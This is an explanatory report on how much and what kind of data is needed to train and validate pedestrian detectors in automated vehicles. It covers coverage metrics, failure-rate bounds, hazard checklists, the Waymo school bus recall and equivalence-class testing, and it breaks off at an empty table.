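The evidence that coverage helps to find faults is weak, and it comes from test inputs rather than training data. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi et al., 2022) repeated an earlier study and confirmed that coverage-guided methods were less effective than gradient-based ones, which calculate how to alter an input so that the network makes a mistake. However, retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-guided methods had found, so the two approaches seem to expose different weaknesses.

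*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) objects that researchers have mostly validated coverage criteria on inputs altered to fool a network. A criterion that is sensitive to such inputs may still fail to find faults on natural images. The dispute continues as researchers propose more criteria. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists new ones for almost every year since 2017, and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews one of the newer ones.

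Ashmore and Banks (2021), in *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, explain that code coverage works because engineers have a complete set of requirements, can break them down into small parts, and can link each part of the code to a behaviour. If all the tests pass but some code never runs, then a requirement is missing, the code is unnecessary, or the tests are incomplete. Neural networks meet none of the conditions that make code coverage work, and the link between a neuron's activation and the network's behaviour is indirect and poorly understood.

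Ashmore and Banks still see other uses for neuron coverage, including deciding whether to collect more training data. This last use is probably closest to the "stabilisation" that Burton and colleagues had in mind. A team could add data in batches, measure coverage after each one, and stop when coverage stops rising. But a plateau shows only that new data activate the network in much the same way as the old data. It does not reveal a gap that all the batches share, such as a lack of snow. A detector that treats wheelchair users as background may also show no new activations when one appears.

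Checking whether the weights have stabilised is a weak test of whether there is enough data, because training runs that start from different random values can produce very different weights and nearly the same behaviour. Retraining the detector on different random selections of drives and comparing its errors for each class would be more informative. If the error on wheelchair users changes greatly between selections, the team probably has too few separate encounters with them. This check works only for classes that the team has already defined and can test.

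### The volume needed for proof

The amount of data needed to train a network is different from the amount needed to prove how rarely the finished system fails. Engineers can repeat training data, generate it on a computer, or fill it with dangerous situations. Evidence of a failure rate has to come from running the finished system on data that had no influence on its development. That data must also contain situations in the same proportions as real traffic, or engineers must know how to correct for the difference.

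The simplest calculation applies to a test with no failures. Suppose the system has collisions independently at a constant rate of λ per kilometre. The probability of driving n kilometres without one is

P(no collisions) = (1 − λ)^n ≈ e^(−λn).

If λ is large, a long drive without a collision is unlikely. Engineers look for the value of λ at which the probability falls to 5%. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so after n kilometres without a collision they can claim with 95% confidence that

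λ ≤ 3/n.

To show that the average distance between collisions is at least D, the system must drive about 3D without a collision. Burton's post for the University of York applies this to the German average of 3.85 million kilometres between collisions, which gives 11.6 million test kilometres. If one collision occurs during the test, the required distance rises to about 18 million kilometres.

A system that matches the German average collision rate has only a 5% chance of driving 11.6 million kilometres without a collision. A system with a tenth of that rate would still fail this test about a quarter of the time. Burton points out that the kilometre count must restart whenever engineers change the function or its environment. He suggests that near misses could help because they are more frequent than collisions, but estimating a failure rate from them requires further assumptions, which need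 their own evidence.

Distance driven to collect training data does not count towards the total of 11.6 million kilometres. Waymo's dataset for the scaling study covers 5.6 million miles (about 9 million kilometres), all driven by human safety drivers. It contains a lot of information about how people drive but no direct evidence of how often an automated system would collide. Even if a finished system had driven the same distance without a collision, it would have fallen short of the total.

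The bound also applies to a single condition, with n as the number of independent encounters. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of wheelchair users, the team needs about 300 test encounters without a miss. At the rate assumed earlier, collecting them through random driving would take almost 42,000 hours. Targeted collection could greatly reduce that time, but the team would then have to argue that the people it recruited resemble those on the street.

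### Rare surprises

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, considers a car that must go 100 million miles between critical accidents. He recommends testing for 3 to 10 times that distance, or up to a billion miles, which is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. He then asks how much safer the car would be after such a test if engineers fixed every problem they found.

The amount of data needed depends on how many types of problem exist. Koopman assumes that a self-driving car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and compares two cases. In the first, there are 100 types of surprise, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. In a billion miles, the car would meet each type about 10 times and would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing any particular type, so with luck engineers could fix them all.

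There could also be 100,000 types, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. The total rate is the same, but the car would meet only about 1% of the types in a billion miles. After engineers had fixed those 1,000 or so, about 99,000 would remain, and the average distance between surprises would be

100 billion / 99,000 ≈ 1.01 million miles.

The car would be almost no safer than before. Halving the rate of surprises would take about 69 billion miles of testing. In general, if type i occurs at a rate λᵢ and the test covers T miles, the expected rate of surprises that remain is

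R(T) = Σ λᵢ · e^(−λᵢT),

which is closely related to missing mass, the probability of types that the data do not contain.

Koopman calls this limit the heavy-tail testing ceiling. His calculation concerns test driving, but it also applies to training data if each surprise is fixed by adding it to the training set. It assumes that every fix works, creates no new problem, and helps with only one type of surprise. A network that generalises well could do better, because learning about one unusual vehicle may help it with others. Koopman puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide, since nobody has shown that real surprises follow one. His blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* concludes only that a heavy tail "could" defeat a process of driving, failing and fixing. It recommends using observed data to imagine other classes of unusual situation, and building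 cars that can detect a surprise and remain safe.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, attribute the essential difficulty to the rarity of safety-critical events and the very large number of variables they depend on, rather than to the shape of the distribution's tail. Most training examples therefore contain almost no information about these events.

Their argument concerns the gradient, which is the direction in which training software adjusts the weights. The software estimates the gradient by averaging over a batch of examples. Let critical events have probability p, and define their rarity as r = −log₁₀ p, so that a one-in-a-million event has r = 6. Liu and Feng compare the ordinary estimate with one that sets the contribution of every non-critical example to zero. They assume that non-critical examples contribute nothing to the true gradient on average,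 and that the size of an example's gradient is unrelated to whether the example is critical. Both estimates then have the same average, but

variance of the ordinary estimate ≥ 10^r × variance of the critical-only estimate.

For a one-in-a-million event, the ordinary estimate has at least a million times the variance. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential in the rarity r, but r is a logarithm, so this means that the variance ratio is at least 1/p, where p is the event's probability.

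The assumptions fit some tasks better than others. Liu and Feng's main example is a model that learns to make other vehicles behave dangerously in a safety test, where ordinary driving is of little use. A pedestrian detector learns a lot from ordinary pedestrians at first. Ordinary images are likely to contribute almost nothing on average only after the detector has learned to handle them, but Liu and Feng expect their other assumption to hold best at the beginning of training. They describe both as simplifications that need not hold exactly. For a detector, the theorem is more useful for explaining why rare examples have so little influence than for estimating how much data it needs.

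Koopman's example and the curse of rarity describe different problems. Surprises occur once every million miles in both of Koopman's cases, but engineers can fix nearly all of them in one case and almost none in the other. How the surprises divide into types therefore matters for a team that fixes one type at a time. However, the example does not depend on a long tail in the usual sense, since all types within each case are equally common. The second case is hard because each type is rare, which is close to Liu and Feng's point.

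Collecting more data in the same way does not easily solve either problem. A larger random sample contains more critical events, but their share of the data stays the same. Liu and Feng report that imbalances in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to one, while existing class-rebalancing methods usually handle less than a thousand to one. They suggest making better use of rare-event data, improving generalisation, and reducing the number of critical situations a car gets into. In support of generalisation, they note that people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours.

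Failure data becomes scarcer as a system improves. If a fleet drives 10 million kilometres and has one failure per million kilometres, engineers have 10 failures to learn from. After they cut the failure rate tenfold, the same distance gives them only one.

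## Coverage of known critical scenarios

At the rate assumed in the volume example, random driving produces one encounter with a wheelchair user about every 139 hours. Engineers who know that such encounters are critical can search for them deliberately, and Burton and colleagues' second criterion requires this for every critical scenario the engineers know about. A team has to list these scenarios, turn each class of scenario into a checkable requirement, and then find or create the data.

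### Where the list comes from

Burton and colleagues mention the physics of the system and its environment as a starting point. A camera needs light, so engineers can predict trouble with a low sun or a dark street before recording any images. Volvo's kangaroo problem followed from geometry. Engineers who had written down the assumption that an animal's feet touch the road could have looked for animals that violate it.

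Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works back to its causes. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) explains that engineers who follow ISO 26262 identify hazards, assess their risk, set safety goals and refine those goals into hardware and software requirements. For the pedestrian detector, the hazard is that the car fails to brake for someone in the road. A child stepping out from behind a parked van belongs on the list of critical scenarios because the car has little time to stop.

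A partial description of the target function can also reveal classes. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is very probably a pedestrian. They then point out that this description does not cover people who are in wheelchairs, have one arm, or have their heads hidden behind something. Each exception is a candidate for data collection.

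Accident records add scenario classes that have already caused harm, but they may not identify the component at fault. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If this is right, more training images of children behind parked cars would have made little difference, and the car's speed near a school would have mattered more.

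Most accident records also involve human drivers, who have different difficulties from perception systems. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recalls that his team tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. The team found this class of scenario by validating the system itself. Accident statistics would probably not have revealed it, because people wear such clothing so that human drivers can see them easily.

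### A structured method: CV-HAZOP

These sources depend on someone thinking of the right question. Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), an established safety method, makes the questioning systematic. Experts combine short guide words, such as "less" or "other than", with each parameter of a system and work out what each resulting deviation would mean. In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision.

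They began with a model of how information travels from a scene to an algorithm, and defined a hazard as anything that causes a loss of that information. They divided the model into seven locations: light sources, the medium the light passes through, single objects, interactions between objects, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Each location has its own parameters, which for the medium are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles.

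The experts then applied 17 guide words to all 52 parameters, giving 884 combinations. For each one, they looked for a meaning, the consequences for the system, and any resulting hazard. Some combinations had no sensible meaning and others had several, and the final list had 947 entries. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, the work took nine computer vision experts a year.

The published *CV-HAZOP Checklist* includes an entry for too few light sources. The right-hand column applies it to the pedestrian detector.

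| Step | Checklist entry | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Location and parameter | Light sources, number | Street lamps at a crossing |
| Guide word | Less | One lamp has failed |
| Meaning | Fewer light sources than expected | Half the crossing is unlit |
| Consequence | Light too faint in parts of the scene | Headlights show a person's legs, but the torso is dark |
| Hazard | The sensor receives too little light from some regions | The detector misses the person or finds them too late |

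The resulting class is people who are only partly lit at night. This class also exposes an ambiguity in the operational design domain, which allows "daylight or street lighting" but leaves unclear whether crossings with a failed lamp are included. The team must either collect data for these crossings or exclude them, and if it excludes them, the car needs a way to recognise them.

Zendel and colleagues tried the checklist on stereo vision, which calculates distance from the images of two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant, 552 not applicable, and 106 impossible to decide from the images. They then searched three well-known test sets for the relevant hazards. KITTI, a set of street scenes, contained 76 of them, or 26%. Two sets of indoor scenes contained 57 and 34. All three sets largely lacked effects of several light sources, the medium and the sensor.

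The researchers also checked whether the hazards mattered by outlining the hazardous areas in the images and running six stereo algorithms. Error rates in these areas were 1.05 to 2.23 times those for the whole image, depending on the algorithm and the test set. Boxes of the same size in random positions had about the same error rates as the whole image, so the smaller area did not explain the difference. The KITTI results are less reliable, because correct distances were available for only about 37% of the pixels in the hazardous areas.

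This is good evidence that experts with a checklist can find difficult images. However, it concerns test data and an older type of stereo algorithm, so it does not show that adding such images to a training set would make a neural network safer. The 26% is also a lenient measure, since one example was enough for a hazard to count as present.

Researchers have since extended the approach. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (2023) covers lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and is meant to improve training sets as well as test sets. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities* (2022), from the University of York, uses guide words to analyse a road vehicle’s perception and feeds the results into its design and verification.

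A checklist built around the loss of visual information doesn't cover how the car should respond to what it detects. It can prompt engineers to ask whether glare hides the stop sign on a school bus, but not whether the car should wait once it has detected the sign.

### From a class to a data requirement

"People partly lit at night" is still only a name. Salay and Czarnecki propose that engineers write requirements for the dataset alongside whatever they can specify about the network's behaviour, and later verify that the collected data comply. They leave the numbers to the developers. For the partly lit pedestrians, a team might write the following, with invented figures:

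| Part of the requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Minimum count | 500 separate encounters for training and 500 more, from other drives, for testing |
| Spread within the class | At least 50 crossings in five cities, at distances of 5 to 60 metres, with no crossing supplying more than 5% |
| Label quality | Annotators overlook fewer than 0.2% of people, checked against lidar |
| Performance target | The detector misses fewer than 1% of people, with 95% confidence |

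The team counts encounters rather than frames because successive frames of the same person add little information. The performance target determines how many test encounters are needed. The earlier figure of about 300 assumes that the detector misses nobody. The number rises to about 470 if it misses one person and about 630 if it misses two, so with 500 encounters the team can accept only one miss.

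A detector tested separately on many classes will pass some of the tests by chance. If its true miss rate were exactly 1% in each of 50 classes, it would still pass in about two of them. Salay and Czarnecki are stricter about individual failures, interpreting ISO 26262 as requiring engineers to treat every test-set failure as serious and assess it, even though neural networks routinely have some test errors.

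The spread requirement prevents a team from recording the same dark crossing 500 times. It also offers some protection if the members of the class do not behave alike. Salay and Czarnecki recommend borrowing boundary value analysis from software testing, which here would mean including the longest distances and the faintest light at which the detector still has to work.

Label quality matters most where images are hard to read. Suppose annotators overlook 5% of the people in dark images. Training then penalises the network whenever it finds one of them, because the labels mark that spot as background. If the test labels have the same fault, a network that misses exactly those people gets a perfect score. A second annotator may miss the same people, so checking the labels requires another source, such as lidar or a staged recording in which the team knows where everyone stood.

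The first three parts describe the data, and only the performance target tests whether the data were sufficient for this network. Salay and Czarnecki tie the acceptable error rate to the function's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which ranges from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. If training cannot achieve that rate, they call for protection elsewhere in the system. For example, when the detector is unsure, a simple rule could treat any object less than eight feet tall as a pedestrian.

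### More examples where the risk is higher

Salay and Czarnecki also want coverage "conditioned by risk", meaning that higher-risk inputs are better represented so that the network makes fewer errors on them. This departs from the usual practice of sampling in proportion to frequency. A proportional sample resembles real traffic, and training on it lowers the average error, but it contains almost no examples of rare dangers.

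They don't derive how large the shift should be, but the learning curve from the volume example gives a rough answer. Let p_k be the frequency of class k, s_k the average harm when the network makes an error on it, and e_k its error rate. The expected harm is

H = Σ p_k · s_k · e_k.

Suppose that each class follows the curve e_k = a · n_k^(−b), with the same a and b and no floor, and that the total number of examples is fixed. The harm is then lowest when

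n_k ∝ (p_k · s_k)^(1/(1+b)).

If a critical class makes up 0.1% of traffic, errors on it are 100 times as harmful as errors on everything else, and b is 0.4, the class should make up about 16% of the training data.

| | Proportional sample | Risk-weighted sample |
|---|---|---|
| Critical share of the training data | 0.1% | 16% |
| Error on the critical class | 100% of baseline | 13% |
| Error on everything else | 100% of baseline | 107% |
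| Average error in traffic | 100% of baseline | 106% |
| Expected harm | 100% of baseline | 50% |

The shift halves the expected harm but increases the average error. A team that chose between the two networks by average error would pick the more dangerous one. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, and in practice training on ordinary pedestrians also helps the network handle unusual ones, which reduces the benefit of the shift.

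Besides causing extra errors on ordinary traffic, enriching the training set makes the network learn the wrong frequencies. If the network estimates the probability that an image belongs to the critical class, its odds will be about 190 times too high in real traffic unless engineers correct them. A car could then brake for people who are not there. The team must also record the true frequencies so it can convert results on an enriched test set into an expected failure rate on the road.

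Risk weighting also requires estimates of harm and frequency for each class before training, and these are least certain for the rarest classes. Engineers must also obtain the examples. They can give existing examples more weight in the loss, and Salay and Czarnecki do require an analysis of whether the loss represents safety. But weighting does not add variety to the data. If the only examples of wheelchair users are ten frames of one man, a network trained with a high enough weight on those frames may simply memorise him.

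### Finding and generating the examples

A team may already have the recordings it needs without knowing where they are. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said in January 2026 that less than 1% of the data from its fleet is helpful, according to Tech Brew. Motional built Omnitag, a machine-learning system that searches audio, video and lidar recordings for the data it needs.

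Salay and Czarnecki suggest collecting the inputs on which a network has low confidence. This works only if the network has low confidence when it is wrong. Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. If a detector confidently classifies a person in yellow as a road sign, this method would not collect the image.

Staged recordings give the team control over who appears, where and in what light, at the price of actors who know that the car is coming. Synthetic data goes further and needs no actors. The simplest kind alters real images. If a function g adds snow to an image I, and the correct answer F should not change, then

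F(g(I)) = F(I),

and the team can reuse the original labels. Salay and Czarnecki cite work that adds snow and rain with generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot tell from real ones. The equation holds only while the pedestrian remains visible. If the added snow hides her, the label asks the detector to find someone who is no longer in the picture.

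Rendering software can build a whole scene and label it exactly because it placed every object. Driving world models, such as the video generators that Besnier and colleagues trained, learn from recordings how a street looks and changes, and can then produce new footage. Labels for this footage are less certain, since the model may not have drawn what the team requested. Tech Brew reports that companies use AI-based simulation to create dangerous weather and broken traffic equipment, and that in January 2026 Nvidia announced Alpamayo, a suite of driving models, simulation tools and datasets. Tech Brew gives no figures for how much any of this improves a system.

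Koopman expects generated data to help with some unusual combinations of familiar things but not to be sufficient, because of its statistical nature. This is a forecast rather than a measured result. One reason to agree with it is that a world model trained on footage with almost no wheelchair users has little basis for depicting them correctly.

Some gains have been measured in simulation, such as the drop in pedestrian collisions after closed-loop training in the data flywheel study. But the test was also simulated, so the result does not show how much of the gain would carry over to real streets.

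To find out, a team can train the detector once on real data and once with generated scenes added, then test both versions on real people from the class. Suppose the team has n real encounters and m generated ones, and each generated encounter is worth a fraction q of a real one. On the same learning curve, the error changes by a factor of

(1 + q · m/n)^(−b).

With 100 real encounters, 10,000 generated ones and b = 0.4, the error falls by 62% if q is 0.1 and by 24% if q is 0.01. The fraction q reflects the gap between synthetic and real images for this class and this network. As m grows, q will probably shrink, because adding more generated scenes does not average out the faults they all share.

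Generated images can make a detector worse. If every image of a wheelchair user in the training set is synthetic and every other image is real, the detector may learn to recognise the rendering instead of the wheelchair. The team can reduce this risk by also generating similar scenes without wheelchair users.

### Waymo and school buses

School buses test whether a fleet can reliably handle a class of scenario just because it is well known and the fleet meets it constantly. In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped when a school bus displays its flashing red lights or extended stop arm. Waymo says that its cars go through thousands of school bus encounters every week, according to the CBS News article *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*.

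The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Waymo on 17 October 2025 after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, later documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall.

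Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. According to its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a long-standing feature kept Waymo's cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. The explanation does not mention a lack of school bus images.

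Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour and reported no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November, it installed new software that prioritised staying put over getting out of the way. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) says the district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said it had updated the software. Some of these may have happened before the update reached every car. By late January 2026, CBS News had counted at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them since the update.

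Waymo said that it met district staff in December to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions", according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). This is targeted collection for a known class of scenario, aimed at the variation within it. WIRED reported on 29 March 2026, in an article that Koopman cites, that a school district had tried to help train the cars to stop for its buses and that the attempt had failed.

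*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the best-documented violation after the update, which happened in Austin on the clear, dry morning of 12 January. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles, all with human drivers, also passed the bus.

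The car's request suggests that its software was uncertain about the bus or its signals, and better training data might have made the request unnecessary. However, the assistant made the immediate error. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause for this or the other Austin incidents.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents under examination took place after November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The regulator still intends to determine their causes. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Citations are an imperfect measure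 because they depend on someone recording the violation and because school buses run far less in summer.

Koopman uses the case to argue that training on a known problem might not fix it. He speculates that the reason is end-to-end learning, in which one network learns the whole path from sensor data to driving decisions. If such a network has learned a bad behaviour, he argues, engineers may struggle to work out which training data would change it. He says the cause remains unsettled. Waymo attributes the original defect to a conflict between two behaviours that appeared after a change in prediction. Its account covers the 12 citations up to mid-November but doesn't explain the later violations, so it does not refute Koopman's explanation.

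Koopman's definition of an edge case makes the matter harder to settle. He counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however common it is on the road, and holds that any mistake without an equipment defect shows that the system was under-trained on something. On this definition, the school bus violations result from missing training data whatever the investigators find. A team deciding what to do next needs to know whether the car failed to recognise the signals, mispredicted the bus, chose the wrong action or received a wrong answer, because more pictures of flashing lights would address only the first problem.

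Koopman also notes that the same object can require opposite responses. A stop sign on the side of a school bus requires a waiting car to stay stopped when it is extended, but not when it is folded back. A dataset could contain a million school buses and still have few that are folding the sign away, which is when the car has to decide whether to move. The data requirement therefore has to cover the states of the bus, including the sign folding away, as well as the bus itself.

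The performance target must account for how often the class occurs. If a fleet meets 5,000 stopped school buses a week and handles 99.9% of them correctly, it will still commit five violations a week. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the fleet would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation, which it could collect in six weeks. A single car that meets a wheelchair user once every 139 hours would need about 475 years of non-stop driving to collect the same evidence for that class.

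## When two inputs belong to the same equivalence class

Requiring 500 encounters with partly lit pedestrians means assuming that those encounters are interchangeable. If they are, 500 may be plenty, but if the class mixes easy cases with hard ones, the total reveals little about the hard ones. Burton and colleagues' third criterion depends on the same assumption, because it requires engineers to reduce unknown critical combinations by identifying equivalence classes.

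### The inference in conventional software

Testers use equivalence classes to avoid running a program on every possible input. Embitel, a software vendor, defines a class as a range of input values for which the behaviour of a software unit should be similar. Suppose a function must return 0 for any negative number. A tester runs it on −1, gets 0, and concludes that it also works for −2 and −500. If K is the class, the inference is

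correct on one x in K ⇒ correct on every x′ in K.

It depends on the homogeneity assumption, which is that the members of K succeed or fail together.

With ordinary code, the tester has some reason to believe this. The function probably contains a line that checks whether the number is below zero, and every negative number then passes through the same instructions. The assumption can still be wrong, for instance if the programmer treated numbers below −100 separately, but a reviewer reading the code would have a good chance of noticing.

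ISO 26262 lists the analysis of equivalence classes among its methods for deriving test cases, according to Embitel. For each integrity level, the standard rates a software method as highly recommended, recommended or neither (Salay and Czarnecki). ISO TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving, also mentions equivalence classes as a way to limit testing effort. However, *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (Cheng and Yan, 2021) points out that the report gives no mathematical definition and lacks the formal guarantees of the classical concept.

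*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) concludes that some of the standard's software techniques suit machine learning or could easily be adapted to it, while many others assume a program written as step-by-step instructions. Equivalence classes fall between these two groups. They still help organise data, but a network applies the same arithmetic to every image, and nothing in that arithmetic marks the boundaries between classes.

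### Labels, required behaviour and actual behaviour

Two images can be equivalent because they have the same labels, because they require the same response, or because the network treats them alike. These three criteria usually group inputs the same way in simple programs, but often don't for a network operating in traffic, as three pairs of scenes show.

| Pair of scenes | Same labels? | Same required response? | Same actual response? |
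|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian at night on a dry road, and one on a wet road | Yes, if the labels omit the road surface | Yes | Perhaps not |
| A stop sign on a fixed pole, and one in a road worker's hand | Yes, if the labels list only objects | No | Perhaps, which would be dangerous |
| An adult on a crossing at noon, and one at dusk | No | Yes | Probably |

Labels are the easiest to check, since a team can count them in a dataset before training a network. To compare required responses, someone has to judge what the car should do in each scene. The team can compare actual responses only after training a network, and those responses can change whenever the team retrains it.

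*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), which deals with driverless freight trains, defines classes by the network's actual behaviour. Two images of obstacles belong to the same class if a continuous path of images connects them and the network gives the same result for every image on the path. According to the paper, researchers assumed until recently that nobody could calculate such classes for image networks, even approximately. Testing one image in such a class establishes the network's result for all the others. But the classes depend on the trained network, so engineers cannot use them to plan the data for its first training run.

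### Adversarial images and a stop sign

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so slightly that people see no difference, although the network changes its answer. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, give the condition that such an image violates. A network f is robust around an image x if, for every image x′,

‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ ⇒ f(x) = f(x′),

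where ‖x − x′‖ is the size of the change and δ is a small limit. The altered image has the same labels as the original and requires the same response. If one exists, the class that contains the original also contains a counterexample to the inference, and finer labels cannot separate the two because no annotator could tell them apart.

This shows that the inference is logically invalid, but not how often it fails for ordinary images. Byun and colleagues consider it unknown whether robustness to such attacks correlates with performance in the absence of an attack.

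Koopman describes two scenes, neither involving tampering, that both contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. Each of the three will appear in any adequate training set. In the first scene, the pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it. The car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they intend to, and then go. In the second, a construction worker is holding the pole, and the car must stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

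A network could identify every object in both scenes correctly, and the vehicle could still drive off too early in the second. The class "person, pole, stop sign" includes scenes that require two different responses, so handling one correctly is no evidence that the system will handle the other correctly. Additional labels would help, and Koopman mentions high-visibility clothing, a visible construction zone and whether the pole touches the road surface. He also notes, however, that the construction zone might be round a corner. He then asks what happens when a student at a street corner has a large stop sign printed on a T-shirt. The detector should report a pedestrian despite the sign.

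Before they have a network, engineers can look for the stop-sign problem by checking whether the car should do the same thing in every scene in a class, but this check cannot find adversarial examples.

### A class with a hidden subgroup

A class can also fail without adversarial images or conflicting responses. In an example with invented figures, the team tests the pedestrian detector on 10,000 night images, each of a different person, and the detector misses 200 of the people. The team treats "pedestrian at night" as one class and reports a 2% miss rate. An engineer then sorts the images by clothing and road surface.

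| Images | Number | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark clothing on a wet road | 200 | 151 | 75.5% |
| All other night images | 9,800 | 49 | 0.5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |

If clothing and road surface made no difference, the detector would have missed about 4 people in the smaller group, but it missed 151. The reported 2% is correct as an average, but it doesn't match the miss rate in either group.

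A small sample would usually miss the problem. If 2% of night images show dark clothing on a wet road, a tester who picks 20 night images at random has about a two in three chance (0.98²⁰) of picking none of them.

The average also depends on the mix. If s is the share of night pedestrians who wear dark clothing on a wet road, then

miss rate = 0.755 · s + 0.005 · (1 − s).

The test images have s = 2%. In a rainy November with s = 10%, the miss rate would be 8%, even though the detector and the class definition are the same.

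The training set is affected too. If the team collects 5,000 night encounters at random, about 100 will involve dark clothing on a wet road, and counting night encounters will not reveal how few there are. If the team splits the class, it can set a minimum for the smaller group. Choosing the split is hard because clothing and road surface are only two of many conditions an engineer could sort by, which is why automated searches for failing subgroups exist.

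Even after the split, neither group satisfies the strict homogeneity assumption, because the detector finds 49 of the people in dark clothing on wet roads and misses 49 of the others. For a learned function, it is better to assume only that every member of a class has roughly the same chance of being missed. One success then proves very little, so the team needs a sample from each class, such as the 300 encounters without a miss that would support a miss rate below 1%.

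### Refining a believed class

Cheng and Yan accept that experts cannot know in advance whether a class is homogeneous. In their method for test data, they call an equivalence "believed" as long as no available test case contradicts it, and describe how to revise it when one does.

Engineers first define categorisations, each of which gives every input exactly one value, such as day or night. They also choose an evaluation function, which might record whether the detector's answer was right. Believed equivalence holds if any two test cases with the same values in every categorisation also have the same evaluation. The definition doesn't require the answers to be correct, so a class in which the detector misses everyone still satisfies it.

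Suppose the categorisations are lighting and clothing, and the detector has so far found every person in the class "night, dark clothing". The team then tests another image from that class, taken on a wet road, and the detector misses the person. This result contradicts the earlier ones. If the team had never tested that class before, the miss would have counted as consistent, because there would have been no earlier result to contradict.

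Engineers change the function if it is wrong, until the new case gets the same evaluation as the others. If the function works as it should, the class was too coarse and they refine it. Cheng and Yan's example of a class that is too coarse involves a white truck in heavy snow, which they expect a detector may fail to see. The missed pedestrian requires a change to the detector. But changing a neural network usually means retraining it on suitable images, so a team concerned with training data has reason to refine the class as well, to work out which images to collect.

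Engineers can refine the equivalence classes by splitting an existing value in two, such as dividing vehicles into white ones and others, or by adding a new categorisation, such as snow or no snow. A split works only if it separates the new case from the cases it contradicts, whereas a new categorisation works by definition, because Cheng and Yan give one value to all the old test cases and the other to the new one. This restores consistency even if the two values mean only "this image" and "every other image", so someone still has to find a meaningful condition that distinguishes them.

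When a network's inputs are a few numbers, such as speed and distance, each categorisation divides the range of one input into intervals. A cut is a threshold inside one of these intervals, and software can search for it. Cheng and Yan add two optional conditions. The threshold must be a minimum distance from existing test cases, and all inputs within a distance ε of the new case must have the same evaluation. The software looks for the largest ε that meets the conditions.

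For networks made of ReLU units, Cheng and Yan prove that mixed-integer linear programming, an established optimisation method, can solve this exactly if the evaluation function is linear and the inputs are bounded. This calculation is too hard for large networks, so the software instead finds the k existing test cases nearest to the new one and moves the new case towards each of them in small fixed steps until the evaluation changes. The shortest of these distances determines the threshold. If every possible threshold would leave too narrow an interval, the software gives a warning.

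Splitting a class can invalidate an earlier claim of full coverage. Suppose the test set contained every pair of values from different categorisations, and the team then splits "wet" into "damp" and "flooded". If only the new image shows a flooded road, the set has no flooded road at dusk and none with a cyclist. Measured coverage falls even though the team has lost no data, so two coverage figures are comparable only if they refer to the same version of the classes. For pairs, Cheng and Yan's upper limit on the number of additional tests grows in proportion to the number of categorisations.

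Cheng and Yan tried the method on small networks for two driving functions published by the software company MathWorks. The lane-keeping network has six numerical inputs, including sideways velocity and the previous steering angle. Its evaluation function assigned the steering output to one of five ranges, from strong left to strong right, so the resulting classes describe actual behaviour. The cruise-control experiment varied three inputs and divided the output similarly.

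| Function | Test cases | Intervals for each input | Possible classes |
|---|---|---|---|
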